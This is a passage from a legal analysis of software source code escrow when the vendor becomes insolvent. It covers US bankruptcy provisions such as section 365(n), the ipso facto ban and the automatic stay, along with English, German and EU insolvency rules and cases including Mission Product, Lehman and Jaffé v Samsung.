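This limit also applies to documents that the vendor should have written but didn't. If nobody recorded how to compile version 6, the laboratory can claim damages, but it cannot make the trustee pay an engineer to write the instructions. The laboratory therefore has to test the deposit for such gaps while the vendor is still solvent.

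### What the Supreme Court changed in 2019

Licensees outside section 365(n), especially those with trademark licences, were still at risk under Lubrizol. In 2007, Raymond warned that Lubrizol would still govern any transaction that failed one of the section's requirements. The Supreme Court removed most of that risk in Mission Product.

Tempnology licensed its trademarks to Mission, a distributor of its products, then filed for chapter 11 and rejected the agreement. The First Circuit held that Mission had lost its right to use the marks. The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one on 20 May 2019, according to SCOTUSblog's *Mission Product Holdings Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC* (2019). Justice Gorsuch dissented on the ground that the dispute was moot and did not defend the First Circuit's view of rejection, as Patterson Belknap's *Trademark Licenses Again* (2019) explains.

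Kagan started from section 365(g), which treats rejection as a breach of contract. Outside bankruptcy, a vendor's breach does not cancel a licence. The vendor may stop performing its remaining duties, but "the debtor cannot rescind the license already conveyed" (quoted in the National Law Review). Tempnology had argued that because Congress protected other intellectual property in section 365(n) but left out trademarks, it must have meant trademark licensees to lose their rights. Kagan answered that section 365(n) had not changed the natural meaning of section 365(g). Her reading is much closer to the Senate's 1988 account than to the House's.

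The decision binds every lower court, unlike the single-judge rulings on which much of escrow law depends. Under it, Lubrizol was wrong about the effect of rejection, and the advice Meisler and colleagues gave in 2010, that trademark licensees would probably lose their marks, is out of date. A licensee whose foreign copyright falls outside the statutory definition should now also keep its right to run the program. Courts will still generally approve a company's decision to reject, so the second step of Phillips's test still applies.

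Source code licensees still need section 365(n). Under the general rule, a bankrupt vendor can stop performing, and handing over a copy of the code or signing joint instructions to an escrow agent seems to count as performance. Section 365(n) requires the vendor to deliver the code and not to interfere with the agent, and it also protects the licensee before the vendor rejects the contract.

Mission Product may also have weakened Hagan's ruling against Ontario Hydro. If rejection has the same effect as an ordinary breach, it probably should not remove a damages clause, which exists to deal with breaches. A software licensee might also try to avoid section 365(n) by relying on the general rule to keep its licence while deducting its losses from the fees. A court would probably be reluctant to allow this, because the waiver of set-off in paragraph (n)(2) would then have little effect.

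According to Singer's *Monopoly Meets Marketplace* (2026), section 365(n) still protects licensees when the licensor is bankrupt but does not cover a bankrupt licensee. Jones Day's *Pennsylvania District Court Applies Hypothetical Test in Determining That Patent License Agreement* (2026) describes an August 2025 federal case in which a software licensor wanted to terminate its licence to the bankrupt MeSearch Media Technologies. The court held that MeSearch could assume the licence because the contract allowed its transfer to a successor without the licensor's further consent. That ruling does not affect what a licensee keeps when its vendor goes bankrupt.

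### A licence now, not the promise of one

An escrow agreement can give the licensee a copy of the source code without giving it permission to use the code. To address this, parties often agree that the vendor "will grant" a licence to modify the code if a release condition occurs, but that wording is risky in bankruptcy.

Logitech's contract with Storm Technology would give it a licence to scanner technology if Storm defaulted on a payment. Storm filed for bankruptcy before that happened. Judge Morgan (2001), in *In Re Storm Technology, Inc*, held that the filing froze Logitech's rights as they stood on that date. Logitech then had only the possibility of a licence, so there was no licence for section 365(n) to preserve.

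The Senate's report gave Logitech some support, because the Senate expected the statute to cover agreements whose term depended on a future event, such as the issue of a patent or approval by the US drug regulator. According to Meisler and colleagues, Morgan rejected this use of the legislative history because she thought the statute's text was plain. Other bankruptcy judges need not follow her, but a licensee would be unwise to count on them to disagree.

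Lawyers for licensees therefore draft a licence that takes effect when the parties sign. It might read: "The vendor hereby grants the licensee a licence to use and modify the source code, which the licensee may exercise only after its release from escrow." As with a promise of a future licence, the licensee cannot use or modify the code before release, but it already holds a licence when the vendor files for bankruptcy.

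Kagan's reasoning makes this wording more valuable, because a bankrupt vendor can stop performing a promise to grant a licence later but can't take back a licence "already conveyed" on signature. A trustee could reply that a licence nobody may use yet is still only a contingent right. The licensee could answer that section 365(n) preserves rights as they stood, including their conditions, and that its express protection of a right to obtain property from another entity would achieve little if it excluded every right that depended on a later release.

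The escrow agreement should likewise give the licensee a present right to receive the deposit when a condition occurs, rather than require the vendor to authorise the release afterwards. The condition must still occur, and if the only condition is the vendor's bankruptcy, the ban on ipso facto clauses may make it unenforceable.

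## Can a bankruptcy filing release the code, and can the trustee prevent it?

If an escrow agreement releases the code only when the vendor files for bankruptcy, the licensee cannot be confident of getting it. Section 365(e)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code, which bans ipso facto clauses, may make that condition unenforceable, but section 365(n) protects the licensee's contractual right to obtain the code "from another entity". Neither provision refers to the other, and no published decision appears to have settled which one prevails. A condition based on the vendor's failure to support the software largely avoids this conflict, but the trustee has other ways to stop a release.

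How hard the trustee fights a release will depend on whether the vendor is reorganising or being liquidated. According to Conley and Bryan's *Software Escrow in Bankruptcy* (1985), a vendor that is reorganising usually wants to keep its licences and escrows in place. A trustee who is liquidating the vendor wants the best price for its code, and copies in other hands reduce that price. Sterba, Savare and Gross report in *Some going concerns* (2020) that buyers typically think code has lost much of its value after any release, even if the licensee has to keep it confidential.

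### The conflict between sections 365(e) and 365(n)

The ban in section 365(e)(1) applies to clauses conditioned on the vendor's insolvency or financial condition, the bankruptcy filing, or the appointment of a trustee. It therefore covers a trigger such as "becomes insolvent" even if the trigger does not mention bankruptcy. It does not cover a release for insolvency that the parties complete before the filing.

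The trustee can point out that the ban protects "any right or obligation" under the contract, as well as the contract itself. Before the filing, the vendor was entitled to keep its code secret and the licensee had no right to see it. If the filing alone reverses this, the clause has modified both sides' rights solely because of the bankruptcy. The trustee can add that section 365(n) does not help the licensee, because it preserves only the rights the contracts provide, and an unenforceable clause provides none.

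The timing of the 1988 statute also supports the trustee. Two articles that Raymond quotes had already warned lawyers about bankruptcy triggers. Warden and Mansour wrote in 1986 that "in no event" should a bankruptcy filing trigger delivery of the code, and Sherman and Berck called such triggers "per se invalid" on 3 October 1988. Section 365(n) became law 15 days later, by the date given in *Bankruptcy Issues in Copyright* (Westermeier, Warden and Damonte, 2010). Congress could have protected bankruptcy triggers by adding one sentence to the statute, but it did not.

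The licensee can reply that a release modifies nothing, because it acquired a conditional right to the code when it signed and the condition has now occurred. It can argue here too that section 365(n) preserves rights together with their conditions. Section 365(n) is also the later and more specific provision, and it expressly forbids the trustee to interfere when a third party holds the code. Kutten, who reprinted the American Bar Association's draft, evidently thought the statute had changed the law, since he wrote that bankruptcy triggers were void "until the passage" of the 1988 Act. In its report, the Senate also asked courts to be sensitive to "reasonable practices that have and will evolve" in technology licensing, and bankruptcy triggers were a common practice.

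The trustee seems to have the better argument on the text. A party that terminates a contract under a bankruptcy clause could also claim that it is only exercising a conditional right, yet section 365(e)(1) plainly bars the termination. The Senate's example of an escrow involved a vendor that was unable or unwilling to supply its product, not one that had merely filed for bankruptcy.

The popularity of bankruptcy clauses also does not prove that they work. Contreras (2022), in *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues*, a textbook chapter on licensing, lists several reasons why clauses that terminate a contract on bankruptcy survive. Lawyers may include them out of habit, because they may be valid abroad, or in case US law changes. He also mentions the theory that the ban on these clauses may not cover less formal signs of insolvency. That theory looks too optimistic, because section 365(e)(1) expressly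 covers a company's "financial condition".

The licensee's best argument is the purpose of the 1988 statute. Raymond thinks a logical reading of Congress's intent would favour release, at least after the trustee has rejected the licence. But he warns that judges might insist on clearer words from Congress, as the Lubrizol court did in 1985.

Section 365(e)(2) exempts contracts in which a party may refuse to deal with a substitute for the other party, such as contracts for personal services. The exemption helps vendors more than licensees. Patent and copyright law generally let a vendor refuse a substitute licensee, but Raymond finds no similar rule that lets a licensee refuse a substitute vendor.

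The Bluberi case came close to testing the conflict. Bluberi, a Canadian maker of gaming machines, was preparing to sell its assets to its largest creditor when it asked the US court for emergency protection under the ipso facto ban alone. AGS, the licensee, objected that the bankruptcy should not stop it from retrieving the escrowed source code. Barnes (2016), in *In re Bluberi Gaming Technologies Inc*, expressed doubts about applying one part of the Bankruptcy Code without the "checks and balances" in the rest, but granted the request because nobody had objected in time. Three weeks later he applied all of section 365, which put both conflicting provisions in force. AGS lost because its contract did not provide for the performance it wanted, so the holding does not decide which provision would have prevailed if the contract had provided for it.

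### Rejected, undecided or assumed

The licensee's chances also depend on what the trustee has done with the licence. Raymond considers them best if the trustee has rejected it, weaker while the trustee is undecided, and weakest if the trustee has assumed it. The table combines his analysis with the rule that rejection counts as a breach. It does not cover the automatic stay, which may require the licensee to get the court's permission first.

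| Release condition | Licence rejected | Trustee undecided | Licence assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy filing or insolvency alone | Disputed | Disputed | Probably unenforceable |
| Rejection by the trustee | Strong claim | Not yet met | Not met |
| Failure of support | Strong claim | Strong claim if support has failed | No claim once the trustee cures the failure, unless support fails again |

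After rejection, a trustee may still argue that a release condition triggered only by the filing gave the licensee no right to the code. Raymond suggests making rejection itself a release condition, since section 365(e)(1) does not list it among the forbidden conditions. A trustee might respond that rejection happens only in bankruptcy, so the clause is in effect an ipso facto clause. This argument is fairly weak because the condition depends on the trustee's decision to stop performing, not on the filing. A licensee can avoid the argument by also naming material breach, which can happen without a bankruptcy.

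A rejection condition works faster in a liquidation than in a reorganisation. In a chapter 7 case, the licence is normally rejected automatically if the trustee does not assume it within 60 days. Westermeier and colleagues expect a trustee to assume a licence only in order to sell it. In chapter 11, the decision can take much longer.

Until the licence is assumed or rejected, a chapter 11 vendor may suspend its own performance and still enforce the contract against the licensee. The licensee can request performance or delivery in writing under section 365(n)(4). It can also ask the court to set a deadline for assumption or rejection. Westermeier and colleagues think this request is much stronger if the licence states that "time is of the essence". If the licensee gets the code during this period and the trustee later assumes the licence, Raymond considers the licensee's continued access questionable.

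Assumption is worst for a licensee that relies on a bankruptcy trigger, since the vendor is keeping its promises and there seems little reason to take its code. Some licensees try to avoid this problem with broad release conditions, such as the departure of the vendor's key engineers. Raymond reasons that, unless a court extends the ipso facto ban to such clauses, the trustee must either accept the release or reject the escrow agreement, which would also lead to release. That may be too hopeful, because if the engineers left when the vendor could not pay them, a judge might well decide that the clause depends on the vendor's financial condition.

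### The automatic stay and the copy in escrow

A licensee with a valid release condition may still break the law by acting on it. The automatic stay bars anyone from trying to take the estate's property or to control it. Whether the stay covers a request to an escrow agent depends partly on what the vendor still owns.

The vendor's copyright and trade secrets become part of the estate, but the deposited copy is separate from those rights. It may belong to the agent, or the vendor may have a right to get it back. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, drew this distinction in 1991 in United States v. Inslaw, which Contreras reproduces. Inslaw had supplied case-tracking software to the US Department of Justice and then filed for bankruptcy. The department kept using enhancements that Inslaw said the department had not paid for, and installed them in 23 more offices. A bankruptcy judge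 held that the department had wilfully exercised control over Inslaw's trade secrets by doing so.

The appeals court reversed. Inslaw had no right to possess the department's copies when it filed for bankruptcy, and the department claimed to own them. The court held that the stay is meant to stop creditors from destroying the estate in a scramble for payment, and that a party does not violate it merely by acting on its own view of a contract dispute. This reasoning is very useful to a licensee that received the source code before the bankruptcy, but less useful to one that asks for it afterwards, because that licensee is trying to obtain something it does not yet have.

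Older cases about escrowed money suggest how a court might treat the deposited code. In Newcomb, which Conley and Bryan discuss, a debtor had put money in escrow, to be paid to the federal government if an appeals court upheld a judgment against him. The court upheld it, and he filed for bankruptcy before the agent paid. The Eighth Circuit ruled in 1984 that the trustee could not recover the money, because the debtor had in substance given it up when he created the escrow. In Heckler, a builder had put money in escrow to guarantee its work for a town and went bankrupt before finishing. The town did not get the money, probably because its claim was less certain than the government's in Newcomb.

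A licensee is in much the same position as the government in Newcomb if its release condition clearly occurred before the filing, but it is closer to the town in Heckler if it is still arguing about whether the vendor's support was adequate. The comparison has limits, since a software vendor does not give up its code by depositing a copy.

Conley and Bryan therefore advise licensees to leave the vendor with as little interest in the deposited copy as possible. The licensee or the agent should own that copy, and the agreement may require its destruction but should never require its return. The agent should be an independent contractor or act for the licensee, because an agent that merely holds the deposit for the vendor may have to give it to the trustee. If the vendor refuses to transfer ownership because this could weaken its trade secret protection, the licensee should at least have a present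 licence to the code.

#### What happened when Codex did not ask the court

The best-known warning about the stay comes from a dispute between Codex, which built communications networks, and Computer Communications, Inc. (CCI), which had agreed to sell it hardware and software in a $12.5 million deal. They signed an amended agreement on 4 November 1980, and CCI filed for chapter 11 two days later. On 30 December Codex gave notice of termination under a clause that made bankruptcy a default, and stopped making its minimum purchases.

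After CCI sued, Codex invoked another clause, which let it stop buying at any time. If CCI responded by ending the contract, Codex would owe CCI between $100,000 and $400,000. The bankruptcy court held that Codex had violated the stay whichever clause it relied on, and awarded CCI $4.75 million in general damages and $250,000 in punitive damages.

Writing for the Ninth Circuit in *In re Computer Communications, Inc* (1987), Judge Tang upheld the $4.75 million in damages. Raymond's account of the outcome also includes the punitive damages, but the district court had already reversed those and the Ninth Circuit did not restore them. Codex argued that the contract was exempt from the ipso facto ban, and therefore from the stay, because Massachusetts law excused it from dealing with a substitute for CCI. Tang held that the contract was property of the estate and that the exceptions to the stay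 did not include executory contracts. He did not decide whether the contract was exempt from the ban. Codex had to ask the bankruptcy court before terminating, even if it had a good contractual reason to do so.

An escrow licensee could make the same mistake. Suppose a vendor abandons its product and files for bankruptcy, and a licensee writes to the escrow agent the next morning to request the code. The abandonment meets the release condition regardless of the bankruptcy, but the request may still violate the stay. Demand release makes this more dangerous, because the agent may hand over the code before the trustee hears of the request. The vendor might lose far less than CCI did, since a licensee bound by confidentiality does less harm than a large customer that stops buying. The loss could still be substantial if a prospective buyer lowered its offer for the code.

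Farella Braun + Martel's *Three Steps Licensees Can Take to Protect Their IP Rights in Bankruptcy* warns that a licensee that knows of the bankruptcy and wilfully violates the stay may owe compensation, legal fees and punitive damages. A 1984 amendment provides for these awards when the violation injures "an individual", so a licensee could argue that a company cannot claim them under that provision. A court could still hold the licensee in contempt.

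#### Whether section 365(n) overrides the stay

Westermeier and colleagues suggest that collecting code from escrow "may be an exception" to the stay because of section 365(n). It would be odd if the law barred the trustee from interfering with a release but also barred the licensee from requesting one. Tang did not consider section 365(n), which was enacted after his decision. But part of his reasoning would apply to it, because Congress had expressly overridden the stay in other parts of the Bankruptcy Code but not in section 365.

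A cautious licensee will therefore ask the court to lift the stay. According to Conley and Bryan, the court must do so if the licensee's interest lacks adequate protection, or if the vendor has no equity in the property and does not need it to reorganise. A software vendor, however, will usually need its source code. The stay generally ends if the court does not hold a hearing within 30 days of the request, and a judge can act sooner, without hearing the vendor, to prevent irreparable harm. This is much faster than a typical escrow arbitration. But lifting the stay only allows the licensee to pursue its request, and the vendor may still have a contractual right to object.

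A licensee that acts before the vendor files for bankruptcy is in a better position. Conley and Bryan cite a 1980 case in which a party gave notice before the filing that the debtor's licence would end on a date after it. The court let the termination proceed because nothing remained "except the mere passage of time". A licensee waiting for the agent to send the code could make a similar argument if the vendor's objection period expired before the filing. The argument is weaker if the period is still running, because the vendor can still object.

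### How assumption can remove the ground for release

A trustee can defeat many release conditions by assuming the licence and curing the vendor's defaults. Suppose the medical laboratory's vendor has failed for two months to fix the fault that prints the wrong patient's name on labels. The laboratory is entitled to the code, but the vendor files for chapter 11 before the laboratory requests it. To assume the licence, the trustee must fix the program or give adequate assurance of a prompt fix. The trustee must also compensate the laboratory for its actual financial loss, such as the cost of checking labels by hand, and give adequate assurance of future performance.

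If the trustee does all this, the breach no longer exists. Raymond thinks the laboratory would then be unlikely to obtain the code, and that a court might reverse a release that had already happened. If the repair works, the laboratory has little reason to complain, since it wanted working software. If support fails again, the laboratory has a better claim than an ordinary creditor, since a default after assumption creates a first-priority claim against the estate, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. The new failure should also meet the release condition.

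A trustee generally has to assume or reject a contract as a whole. In 1985, before section 365(n) existed, Conley and Bryan recommended separate agreements for the object code, the source code and maintenance, so that a trustee who rejected one could not take back everything. The disadvantage now is that the trustee may be able to assume the object code licence, which brings in fees, and reject the maintenance agreement, which costs money to perform. If the only release condition is rejection of "the licence", the laboratory will be paying for a program that nobody maintains, with no right to the source code. The condition should therefore cover rejection of any of the agreements.

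### When the trustee transfers the contract to a buyer

After assuming a contract, the trustee can usually assign it to a buyer, even if the contract forbids assignment, provided the buyer gives adequate assurance that it will perform. Raymond concludes that a licensee probably cannot block the assignment, though he found no cases about exclusive licences.

A release condition based on the transfer may also fail. Section 365(f)(3) prevents a clause from terminating or modifying a contract, or a right under it, because the trustee has assigned the contract. As with a bankruptcy trigger, the argument is that a clause modifies the parties' rights if it makes the code available to the licensee solely because of the assignment.

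Change-of-owner conditions are safer when they depend on more than the transfer itself. Baldia's version requires that the transfer prevent the vendor from performing its obligations. A condition could instead release the code if the buyer fails to join the escrow agreement within 30 days, though a trustee could still call that a penalty for assignment. Section 365(f)(3) does not clearly apply to a change-of-control trigger based on a sale of the vendor's shares, because the contract stays with the same company and nobody assigns it.

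### Selling the code free of the licence

A sale under section 363(f) can be more dangerous for licensees than an assignment, because it lets a trustee sell property free of other people's interests in it. If a licence counts as such an interest, the buyer may get the program free of the licences. The protection that section 365(n) gives licensees after rejection might then not apply, because the trustee will not have rejected their contracts.

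The main cases concern land. Section 365(h) protects tenants when a bankrupt landlord rejects their lease, and Congress modelled section 365(n) on it. In Precision Industries v. Qualitech Steel (2003), the Seventh Circuit held that a landlord could sell its property free of a tenant's right to stay. Raymond explains that the judges read section 365(h) as applying only when the trustee rejects the lease, and section 363 as governing sales. They acknowledged that the sale might affect the tenant as rejection would. But a tenant could ask for "adequate protection" of its interest under section 363(e), and this tenant had neither asked for it nor opposed the sale.

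A Massachusetts bankruptcy court refused to follow that decision in Haskell (2005). The judge reasoned that if the landlord could remove the tenant by selling the building, it would be "doing indirectly what it could not do directly". The objection is sensible, because few bankrupt landlords would bother to reject a lease if a sale would end the tenant's rights completely. But Haskell carries much less authority than Precision because it is the ruling of a single bankruptcy judge.

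The Ninth Circuit sided with Precision in 2017, in a case about the Spanish Peaks resort in Montana. It allowed a sale free of two leases that the trustee had not rejected. But it also relied on state law, under which foreclosure of an earlier mortgage would have ended the leases anyway. A trustee selling software will not always have a similar argument, because a buyer of a copyright generally takes it subject to earlier written licences.

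The Crumbs Bake Shop case is closer to software because it concerned a cupcake chain's trademark licences. In 2014 a New Jersey bankruptcy judge held that a sale under section 363(f) did not end the licensees' rights without their consent. They had not objected to the sale, but he did not treat their silence as consent because the sale documents had not made clear that their rights were at risk. He also extended section 365(n) to trademarks, a step that the Supreme Court's Mission Product decision has since made largely unnecessary.

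There is good reason to treat software differently from land, because many people can use the same program at once, while a buyer cannot occupy a building until the old tenant leaves. Raymond suggests that a trustee could sell the software while its licensees continued to use it, particularly if their licences were non-exclusive and they did not compete with the buyer. Source code in escrow is a harder case, because a release can reduce the value of what the buyer is paying for. A judge might protect the licence but still allow the sale to end the right to a future release. Neither the lease cases nor Crumbs decided whether a sale can end that right.

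### What a licensee can do

The safest release condition describes the loss of service the licensee fears. It might read, "the vendor or its trustee has not corrected a critical fault within ten days of written notice, or has rejected the licence or the maintenance agreement." The trustee cannot easily call this an ipso facto clause, because a solvent vendor that stopped repairing faults would also have its code released. Conley and Bryan would also state why prompt maintenance matters to the licensee, so the clause does not look like a disguised financial condition. Finnegan advises licensees to include source code and maintenance rights in the licence itself.

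Conley and Bryan also propose an arrangement in which the escrow agent uses the source code to repair the licensee's program, and the licensee never receives the code. This gives the trustee less to object to and protects the vendor's secrets, but it requires an agent with capable programmers rather than one that only stores deposits.

A bankruptcy trigger can stay in the contract as an additional release condition. It may work if the trustee doesn't contest it, or if a court accepts the licensee's reading of section 365(n), but it is risky as the only condition.

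Once the vendor has filed, the licensee should send the trustee a written request under section 365(n)(4) before approaching the escrow agent. The statute provides for that request, so sending it probably does not violate the stay. The letter should identify the clauses that entitle the licensee to support or to the code, because AGS lost for lack of such a right. If the trustee neither performs nor delivers, the licensee can ask the court to enforce the request, to lift the stay so that the agent may release the code, and to set a deadline for the trustee's decision. If the trustee then rejects the licence, the licensee should state in writing that it is keeping its rights and request the code again under paragraph (n)(3).

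The licensee also has to watch for a sale and object before the court approves it. In its objection, the licensee can request adequate protection under section 363(e) and state that it does not consent to losing its rights. Sterba and colleagues note that a buyer may offer to maintain the software, or to pay the licensees, if they agree not to take the code from escrow.

Customers of Powin, an American maker of battery storage systems, objected to the sale of its assets in August 2025. The company spent most of a day negotiating with them before a New Jersey bankruptcy judge approved the $54 million sale, Law360 reports. The buyer, FlexGen, acquired all of Powin's intellectual property, including its software. According to pv magazine's *FlexGen completes Powin acquisition, expands its battery fleet* (2025), FlexGen also hired former Powin employees to keep supporting customers' systems,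 though the objections may not have caused that hiring.

An escrow licensee in the same position should ask that the sale order state that the buyer takes the software subject to the licence, the escrow agreement and the licensee's rights under section 365(n). Otherwise, the licensee may have to argue after the sale that its right to the code survived, against a buyer that paid for the software assuming that right had ended.

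## Do other legal systems enforce release on insolvency?

English and US courts can disagree about whether the same insolvency clause is enforceable. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, its subsidiary Lehman Brothers Special Financing (LBSF) had first claim on securities bought with investors' money, but the contracts gave the investors first claim if LBSF went bankrupt. The English courts upheld that term, but in January 2010 a New York bankruptcy judge held that it was an unenforceable ipso facto clause. US courts later upheld similar terms under an exemption for swap agreements, but that exemption would not help a software licensee.

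A release condition based on the vendor's insolvency raises the same problem, especially if the vendor and the licensee are in different countries. English judges look mainly at the clause's commercial purpose, while in Germany much depends on whether the vendor had already transferred the right.

### England: the purpose of the clause

England's anti-deprivation rule stops a company from agreeing that, if it goes bankrupt, its property will pass to someone else and out of its creditors' reach. The rule dates from the 18th century, and Lord Collins restated it in the UK Supreme Court's Lehman case, *Belmont Park Investments PTY Limited v BNY Corporate Trustee Services Limited* (2011). It applies only if bankruptcy triggers the loss and the creditors would otherwise have had the property. Even then, a commercial transaction made in good faith does not break the rule unless one of its main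 purposes was to deprive the bankrupt company of its property.

The Lehman clause passed this test. The investors had in substance provided the securities, and their priority in a bankruptcy had helped the notes they bought earn a triple-A credit rating. Many events unconnected with insolvency could also change the priority, and Collins took this as evidence that nobody had set out to evade the insolvency laws.

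An ordinary escrow agreement would probably pass too, because the vendor keeps its copyright and its own copy of the code, and the licensee gets only what it needs to keep a program running. Naming abandonment and uncured breach as release conditions also helps, since the insolvency trigger then looks less like a device to defeat creditors. A liquidator could reply that much of the code's value comes from its secrecy, which release would destroy. That argument would be much stronger against a clause that transferred the copyright to the licensee for nothing.

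Collins added that it may be important, and sometimes decisive, that the property came from the person who would receive it on bankruptcy. A customer that paid for a custom program, as FilmFlex did, therefore has a better case than one that licensed a standard product.

Drafting around the rule is less effective. Lawyers had argued that if a contract limits a right from the start, the owner loses nothing when the limit takes effect. Collins rejected this "flawed asset" theory as a general defence because it would leave the rule with almost no content. A clause saying that the vendor's code will remain secret only "until insolvency" would therefore not save the release by itself. Collins accepted that a licence may end when the licensee goes bankrupt, but that returns a right to its owner, whereas an escrow release takes something from the owner.

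The rule does not apply if the loss happens before bankruptcy and for a reason other than the bankruptcy. If a vendor abandons its product in March and the licensee collects the code in April, a liquidator appointed in June cannot use the rule to recover it. The law is less clear if support fails only after the liquidator's appointment. The Court of Appeal thought the rule would then prevent the loss whatever the reason for it, but the Supreme Court left the question open.

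A licensee would also gain little by replacing "enters liquidation" with "becomes insolvent". A judge pointed out in 1861 that people usually become insolvent before they become bankrupt, so an exception for clauses triggered by insolvency could defeat the rule in every case. Collins did not have to decide whether that is still the law.

A parent company's failure may be a safer trigger. The Lehman parent company filed for bankruptcy 18 days before its subsidiary LBSF did. Collins held that the investors' priority took effect when the parent filed, which was another reason the rule did not apply. A licensee whose vendor is a subsidiary could therefore also name the parent's insolvency as a release condition, although a healthy subsidiary might then have to release its code while its engineers were still working as usual.

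#### The 2020 limits on suppliers

The Corporate Insolvency and Governance Act 2020 added section 233B to the UK's Insolvency Act. The section stops a supplier of goods or services to an insolvent company from using an insolvency clause to terminate the contract or do "any other thing". It does not restrict the company's customers, so it does not affect a software licensee's release right under the licence when the vendor becomes insolvent. It may even help the licensee, because the vendor's suppliers may have to keep serving the vendor.

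The escrow agreement is a harder case, because the agent supplies a storage service to the vendor as well as to the licensee. A liquidator could argue that releasing the code is "any other thing" done because of the vendor's insolvency. The licensee could answer that the section exists to maintain supplies to a struggling company, and that releasing the code doesn't cut off any supply. It would be sensible for the licence to include the right to release too, and to require the vendor to sign joint instructions. FilmFlex obtained its code through a duty of that kind, though a liquidator may be harder to compel.

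### Germany: whether the right has already passed

Section 103 of the German Insolvency Code applies to contracts that neither side has fully performed when insolvency proceedings open. The *insolvency administrator*, the German counterpart of a trustee, may either perform the contract and demand performance in return or refuse to perform. If the administrator refuses, the licensee has only a claim for damages, which is unlikely to be worth much in most cases, according to the trade article *Licenses at Risk*. The article also says that administrators often terminate licences to renegotiate them on better terms for the estate. The licensee can demand a prompt decision, but it cannot choose to keep the licence, as it could under section 365(n).

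In 2007 the German government proposed to exempt licences from the administrator's choice, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Developments in IP Licensing Under German Insolvency Law*. At a parliamentary hearing the following April, recorded in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll*, one witness complained that no wording in a licence could protect it from the licensor's insolvency. The proposal never became law. Baker McKenzie's *What does this practically mean for licensors and licensees?* concludes that neither legislation nor case law offers licensees a completely secure solution.

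Under section 119, an agreement that excludes or limits in advance the administrator's choice under section 103 is invalid, as Mayer Brown (2024) explains. A clause that ends the contract on insolvency can be such an agreement, because it leaves the administrator nothing to choose.

But section 119 does not defeat every insolvency clause. In October 2022 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a termination clause triggered by insolvency alone is invalid if it departs, without a legitimate reason, from the statutory rights to terminate. Judges assess the reason as of the date of the contract. The ruling concerned termination, not the release of code, but a licensee would be wise to record in the contract why it could not wait for an administrator's decision. Conley and Bryan recommended a similar statement for American contracts.

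#### The ruling of 17 November 2005

The most useful German decision for escrow is the Federal Court of Justice's judgment in IX ZR 162/04. A software developer's contract with another company allowed either side to terminate for good cause. On termination, the source code and the rights to use and distribute it would pass to the other company in return for a payment. The developer became insolvent, and its administrator refused to perform the contract. The other company then terminated the contract and claimed the rights.

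The court held that the rights had passed. German law distinguishes a promise to transfer something from the transfer itself. The developer had made the transfer, subject to a condition, before its insolvency, so the administrator could not stop it by refusing to perform. It did not matter that the other company could bring about the condition by giving notice. Section 119 did not invalidate the clause, because the right to terminate depended on good cause, not on insolvency.

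*Open Source in der Insolvenz* cites this judgment when discussing rights that the licensee keeps despite the administrator's choice. The judgment seems to contradict the witness who told the Bundestag that no contract could be drafted to secure such rights. But it protected a conditional transfer of rights for a payment, and an ordinary licence with annual fees and continuing duties is much more exposed to the administrator's choice.

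As in Logitech's dispute with Storm, the outcome may depend on a few words in the contract. If the vendor "hereby transfers" rights in the code on condition that support fails, the licensee has a good argument under the 2005 judgment. But the administrator can refuse to perform a promise that the vendor "will transfer" them.

Under the judgment, a conditional transfer can cover software written after the agreement, but only if the software exists when the proceedings open. If the medical laboratory's vendor were German and had opened proceedings on 1 June, the laboratory could claim rights in version 7, finished in May, but not in version 8, finished in July.

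A licensee that has paid in full may not need a conditional transfer. German courts had long disagreed about whether a licence survives the licensor's insolvency. Jones Day's *Cross License Agreements in German Insolvency Proceedings* (2013) reports that one court upheld an irrevocable licence, while a Berlin court held in 2012 that administrators could reject non-exclusive licences. In 2015 the Federal Court of Justice said that both sides have normally performed a licence contract in full once the licensor has granted the licence and the licensee has paid the price. Section 103 then does not apply. This should protect the right to run a program bought for a single fee, but it does little for a licensee that pays every year or still needs the source code.

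### What EU law adds

EU law has not replaced these national rules with a single one, but its 2019 directive on preventive restructuring, which covers companies trying to avoid insolvency, restricts ipso facto clauses. Creditors may not terminate an executory contract, or modify it to the debtor's detriment, solely because the debtor has sought or begun a restructuring. That wording is close to the American ban, and a vendor could use it to challenge a release condition triggered by the restructuring. It would not prevent a release triggered by the vendor ceasing to repair faults.

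In December 2022 the European Commission proposed a further insolvency directive, mainly about matters such as recovering assets and selling a business quickly. The proposal contained no general ban on insolvency clauses. It would have let the buyer of an insolvent business take over the contracts it needed without the other party's consent, unless the buyer competed with that party. For example, an airline's consent would have been needed if a rival airline bought its insolvent scheduling software vendor and wanted to take over the contract. The final directive may differ from the proposal, and each country has to write it into its own law, so an airline would need to check both the directive and its vendor's national law before relying on this exception.

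### Jaffé v Samsung: a German choice in an American court

Qimonda, a Munich company that made memory chips, opened insolvency proceedings in January 2009. It owned about 10,000 patents, some 4,000 of them American. Competitors such as Samsung, IBM and Intel had cross-licences with Qimonda, under which each company let the other use its patents. Qimonda's administrator, Michael Jaffé, wrote to them that under section 103 their licences were "no longer enforceable". He wanted to replace the cross-licences with licences that paid the estate in cash.

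Jaffé had also opened a case in Virginia under chapter 15 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets American courts assist a foreign insolvency proceeding. He asked for power to administer Qimonda's American assets. The court could grant this only if it found under section 1522(a) that the interests of creditors, other interested parties and the debtor were "sufficiently protected". The licensees argued that they needed section 365(n) for that protection.

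After a four-day hearing, the bankruptcy judge weighed the harm to each side. Jaffé's economist estimated that new licences for the memory-chip patents would bring in $47 million a year, a small fraction of what the licensees spent on research. Jaffé testified that applying section 365(n) would make the American patents "largely worthless". The judge accepted that the estate would lose money, but pointed out that it could still sell licences to companies without one.

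The licensees had built factories and research centres in the United States on the assumption that Qimonda would not sue them. A new chip factory could cost more than $5 billion, and so many patents covered each product that nobody could design around them all. Jaffé's offer of new licences at a reasonable and non-discriminatory royalty reduced the danger, but the licensees had already spent their money and could no longer avoid the royalty by designing a different product. A later owner of the patents might also become insolvent in Germany and cancel the new licences. The judge could not put a figure on this risk but considered it very real.

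In *Dr. Michael Jaffe v. Samsung Electronics Company* (2013), Judge Niemeyer of the Fourth Circuit upheld the bankruptcy court's decision that Jaffé could administer the American patents only if he let the licensees keep their rights under section 365(n). The US government had objected that section 365(n) could not restrict German insolvency law in Germany. Niemeyer answered that the bankruptcy court had only set a condition on the power it gave Jaffé over assets in the United States.

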